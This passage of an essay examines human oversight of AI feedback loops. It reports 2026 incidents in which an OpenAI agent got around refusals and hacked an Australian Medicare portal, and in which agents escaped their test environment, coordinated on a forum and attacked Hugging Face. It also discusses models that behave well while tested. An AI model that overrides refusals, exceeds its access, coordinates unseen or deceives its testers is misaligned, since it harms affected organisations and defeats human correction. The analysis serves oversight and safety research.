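A commenter on the essay objects that the proposal is a non-starter because it makes AI safe mainly by crippling its capabilities. Worley accepts that description and replies that most AI safety policies work this way. He intends the rule as one a government might impose. This partly answers the objection, because a developer that gave up feedback on its own would lose customers to competitors that kept it. A government would still have to decide which uses were worth losing, and its rule wouldn't bind developers abroad.

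Jordan Reynolds, another commenter, points out that industry has used closed-loop AI since the mid-1990s. Most advanced process manufacturing plants use model predictive control, some of it with neural networks that estimate the state of the process. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction they can adjust anything.

For example, a controller might be able to open a valve by at most two percentage points a minute and never beyond 70%. If its sensor fails while the valve is at 50%, an operator who notices within five minutes will find the valve at 60% at most. When the controller's speed is limited, the harm a fault can do depends on how long people take to notice it. Reynolds recommends that anyone who writes rules about human involvement start from solutions like this.

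This is good advice for self-driving cars and chemical plants, where engineers know which quantities are dangerous and can set a limit on each. It is harder to apply to an agent that can run any command on a computer, because there is no short list of quantities to limit and the agent can delete a disk as quickly as it can create a folder.

### Acting, learning and human correction

Separating the loops Worley mentions makes his argument easier to judge, because a system can be open in one loop and closed in another.

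| Loop | What feedback changes | If the loop is open |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | The next action in the same task | The agent can't adapt to surprises or respond to a stop command |
| Learning | The policy the agent uses in later tasks | The agent repeats its mistakes, but its policy stays the one that people tested |
| Human correction | The agent's training and permissions, and whether it runs at all | Nobody corrects a wrong goal or a faulty measure |

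A thermostat acts on feedback but doesn't learn from it, and hardly anyone would call it a threat. Worley's reason, that people should have a say before a system improves, applies to learning. A ban on every autonomous system without a human in the loop would also cover systems that only act on feedback, including, in principle, thermostats.

Unsupervised learning can also contaminate a system's training data. Another comment on the essay describes a chatbot that researches the facts in its own answers, retrains on the results and discards training text that contradicts them. If 60 of 100 documents give the wrong date for a battle and the system goes by the majority, it keeps those 60 and discards the 40 that were right. All the documents left for the next round give the wrong date, so the system can't learn the correct one from them.

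Acting and learning are hard to separate in language models, because an agent can write notes for itself and read them in later sessions even if its developers leave the model's trained parameters unchanged. If it notes that one website blocks its requests but another route gets through, it will behave differently next week, and a rule about training would not cover that change.

Reynolds would call such a system closed-loop only if it also feeds back an evaluation of how well its outputs met an objective, so a model that only reads its own earlier text doesn't qualify. This matches the narrow definition of feedback for agents, but most tool-using agents still qualify, since an error message or a failed test is an evaluation. Worley concedes that for language models it is more useful to ask how much information a system feeds back and how extensively the system uses that information.

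Feedback that an agent uses while acting can be dangerous even if the agent doesn't learn from it, because a controller compensates for anything that keeps it from its target. A thermostat turns on the heat to offset an open window, even if someone opened the window to cool the room.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way around blocks that were telling it "no", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

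Each refusal was accurate feedback, and the agent responded by trying something else. A script with a fixed list of requests would have received the same refusals but would not have broken into anything. If the test scored only the agent's answers, a figure from a hacked server would also have received the same score as one from a public web page.

### When can people correct an agent?

People in the outer loop can correct for a faulty measure or a goal that ignores prohibitions, but only if the resulting harm is repairable. They also have to see the error and recognise it as one in time to limit the harm.

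The Medicare breach shows how long this can take. The dates below come from government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November, and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. (In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened.)

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 54 |
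| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI did not record the breach until the second half of the 88 days before the portal went offline. The company found it only because it had begun reviewing its agents' behaviour after they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Australian government hadn't noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Albanese said an investigation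 would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Rare errors are hard to find because people have to review so many runs. If one run in a million ends in a break-in, reviewers need to read about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. No group of people could read that much, so the outer loop now depends partly on language models as judges, which have been unreliable at spotting false success.

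OpenAI took another 29 days to report what it had found. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Waiting for better information makes sense before an irreversible action, but a company can correct or withdraw a warning. Meanwhile, the portal stayed open to anyone who found the same weakness. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform those affected even with only partial information.

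The warning then went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Staff took another four days to confirm the weakness and shut the portal.

The harm in this case was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access, and the portal held only statistics. If the agent had copied medical records, no later correction could have made them private again.

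In September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government considered making such reports compulsory, and in November announced plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

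Compulsory reporting can shorten the delay between finding an error and telling those affected, but it doesn't help when the company sees an error and misreads it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the lawsuit, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because agents were searching their test environment for vulnerabilities, but the company took this for part of an evaluation of the agents' abilities and let the tests continue. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes these claims, which no court has yet tested.

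The lawsuit also describes a correction that didn't last. OpenAI repaired the test infrastructure after an outage on 4 July and resumed three days later, but by 9 July the agents had regained access to the internet. They had meanwhile set up a forum to coordinate their actions. This created a loop that nobody had designed, with one agent's output becoming another's observation. Over the following week, about 700 agents allegedly took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. At that rate, a person who reviewed the records every morning could find more than 2,000 new actions each time. As in any loop with a delay, the situation may already have changed by the time someone makes a correction.

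Asking a person to approve each action in advance avoids the delay, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Someone who has clicked "yes" to 200 harmless requests probably won't read the next one carefully, so it makes more sense to ask only about the few actions that nobody could undo.

### Must alignment succeed on the first critical try?

Some researchers expect the outer loop to fail completely when it matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will at some point run an AI system capable of killing everyone. If they have failed at alignment, which means making the system pursue what people intend, nobody will be left to correct it. They therefore have to succeed on the "first critical try", whereas most difficult engineering has needed many failures before it worked.

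Yudkowsky also doubts that test results from weaker systems would carry over to stronger ones. A system that can't overpower people has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once it can. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle but claims that people aren't on course to solve it in time.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on whether the tests carry over. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system would turn against people if it could succeed. If such systems give themselves away in 70% of tests, a clean test lowers the chance to

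0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%.

If they always behave well when they couldn't succeed, a clean test leaves the chance at 20%, and so do ten thousand clean tests.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often treats two claims as one. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can't learn much about it from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers can use ordinary trial and error to build toy models of alignment failures and to work toward standards they can't yet meet for understanding the inside of a model.

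In the example above, researchers could replace the assumed 70% with a measured value by deliberately training a small system to turn against its users when it can succeed, then counting how often their tests expose it. Yudkowsky could answer that the value holds for the small system and may be far lower for one that can recognise a test. The disagreement is then partly about how similar strong systems will be to weak ones, which experiments on weak systems can't fully settle. But researchers can repeat the measurement as systems get stronger and see whether the value falls. Some also doubt that there will be a single critical try. If people hand over control in many steps, an imperfect test could help at each one.

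Iterative design means building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so those who want to improve the odds should concentrate on the cases where it fails. It could fail because AI improves too quickly, because a system deceives its developers, or because people don't notice a problem. Training a model to produce answers that people approve of rewards it for hiding faults as well as for avoiding them.

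Where to direct effort depends on how much it would reduce the risk in each case. Suppose iterative design has a 70% chance of working, and the risk of disaster is 5% if it works and 80% if it fails. The total risk is then 27.5%, and 24 of those 27.5 points come from the cases where it fails, which supports Wentworth's argument. But if better testing could halve the risk where iteration works, it would remove 1.75 points from the total. To achieve as much, work on the other cases would have to cut their risk from 80% to about 74%. That may be hard, because people who can't test their ideas have little way of knowing which ones help.

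The cases may also overlap. Developers who can't safely test a complete system may still be able to test its parts, such as the monitor that should raise an alarm or the barrier between the agent and the internet. The Hugging Face attack was a real failure of such parts, and it happened while people could still investigate and make changes.

Christiano does think that the critical try makes alignment far harder, though more for institutions than for science. In most engineering, a failure such as a collapsed bridge forces the builders to solve the problem. With AI, people can build more powerful systems without having solved alignment, and they have no clear way to tell which of their experiments resemble the real case.

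The events of September 2026 give that view some support. The California lawsuit says that an agent escaped during a training session on 20 September and that OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models five days later. Infobae reports that, according to the state, the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October. Engineers can sometimes repair a known fault in days, so a short pause doesn't prove carelessness. But if the state's account is right, OpenAI had only about five days to find out whether its repair worked.
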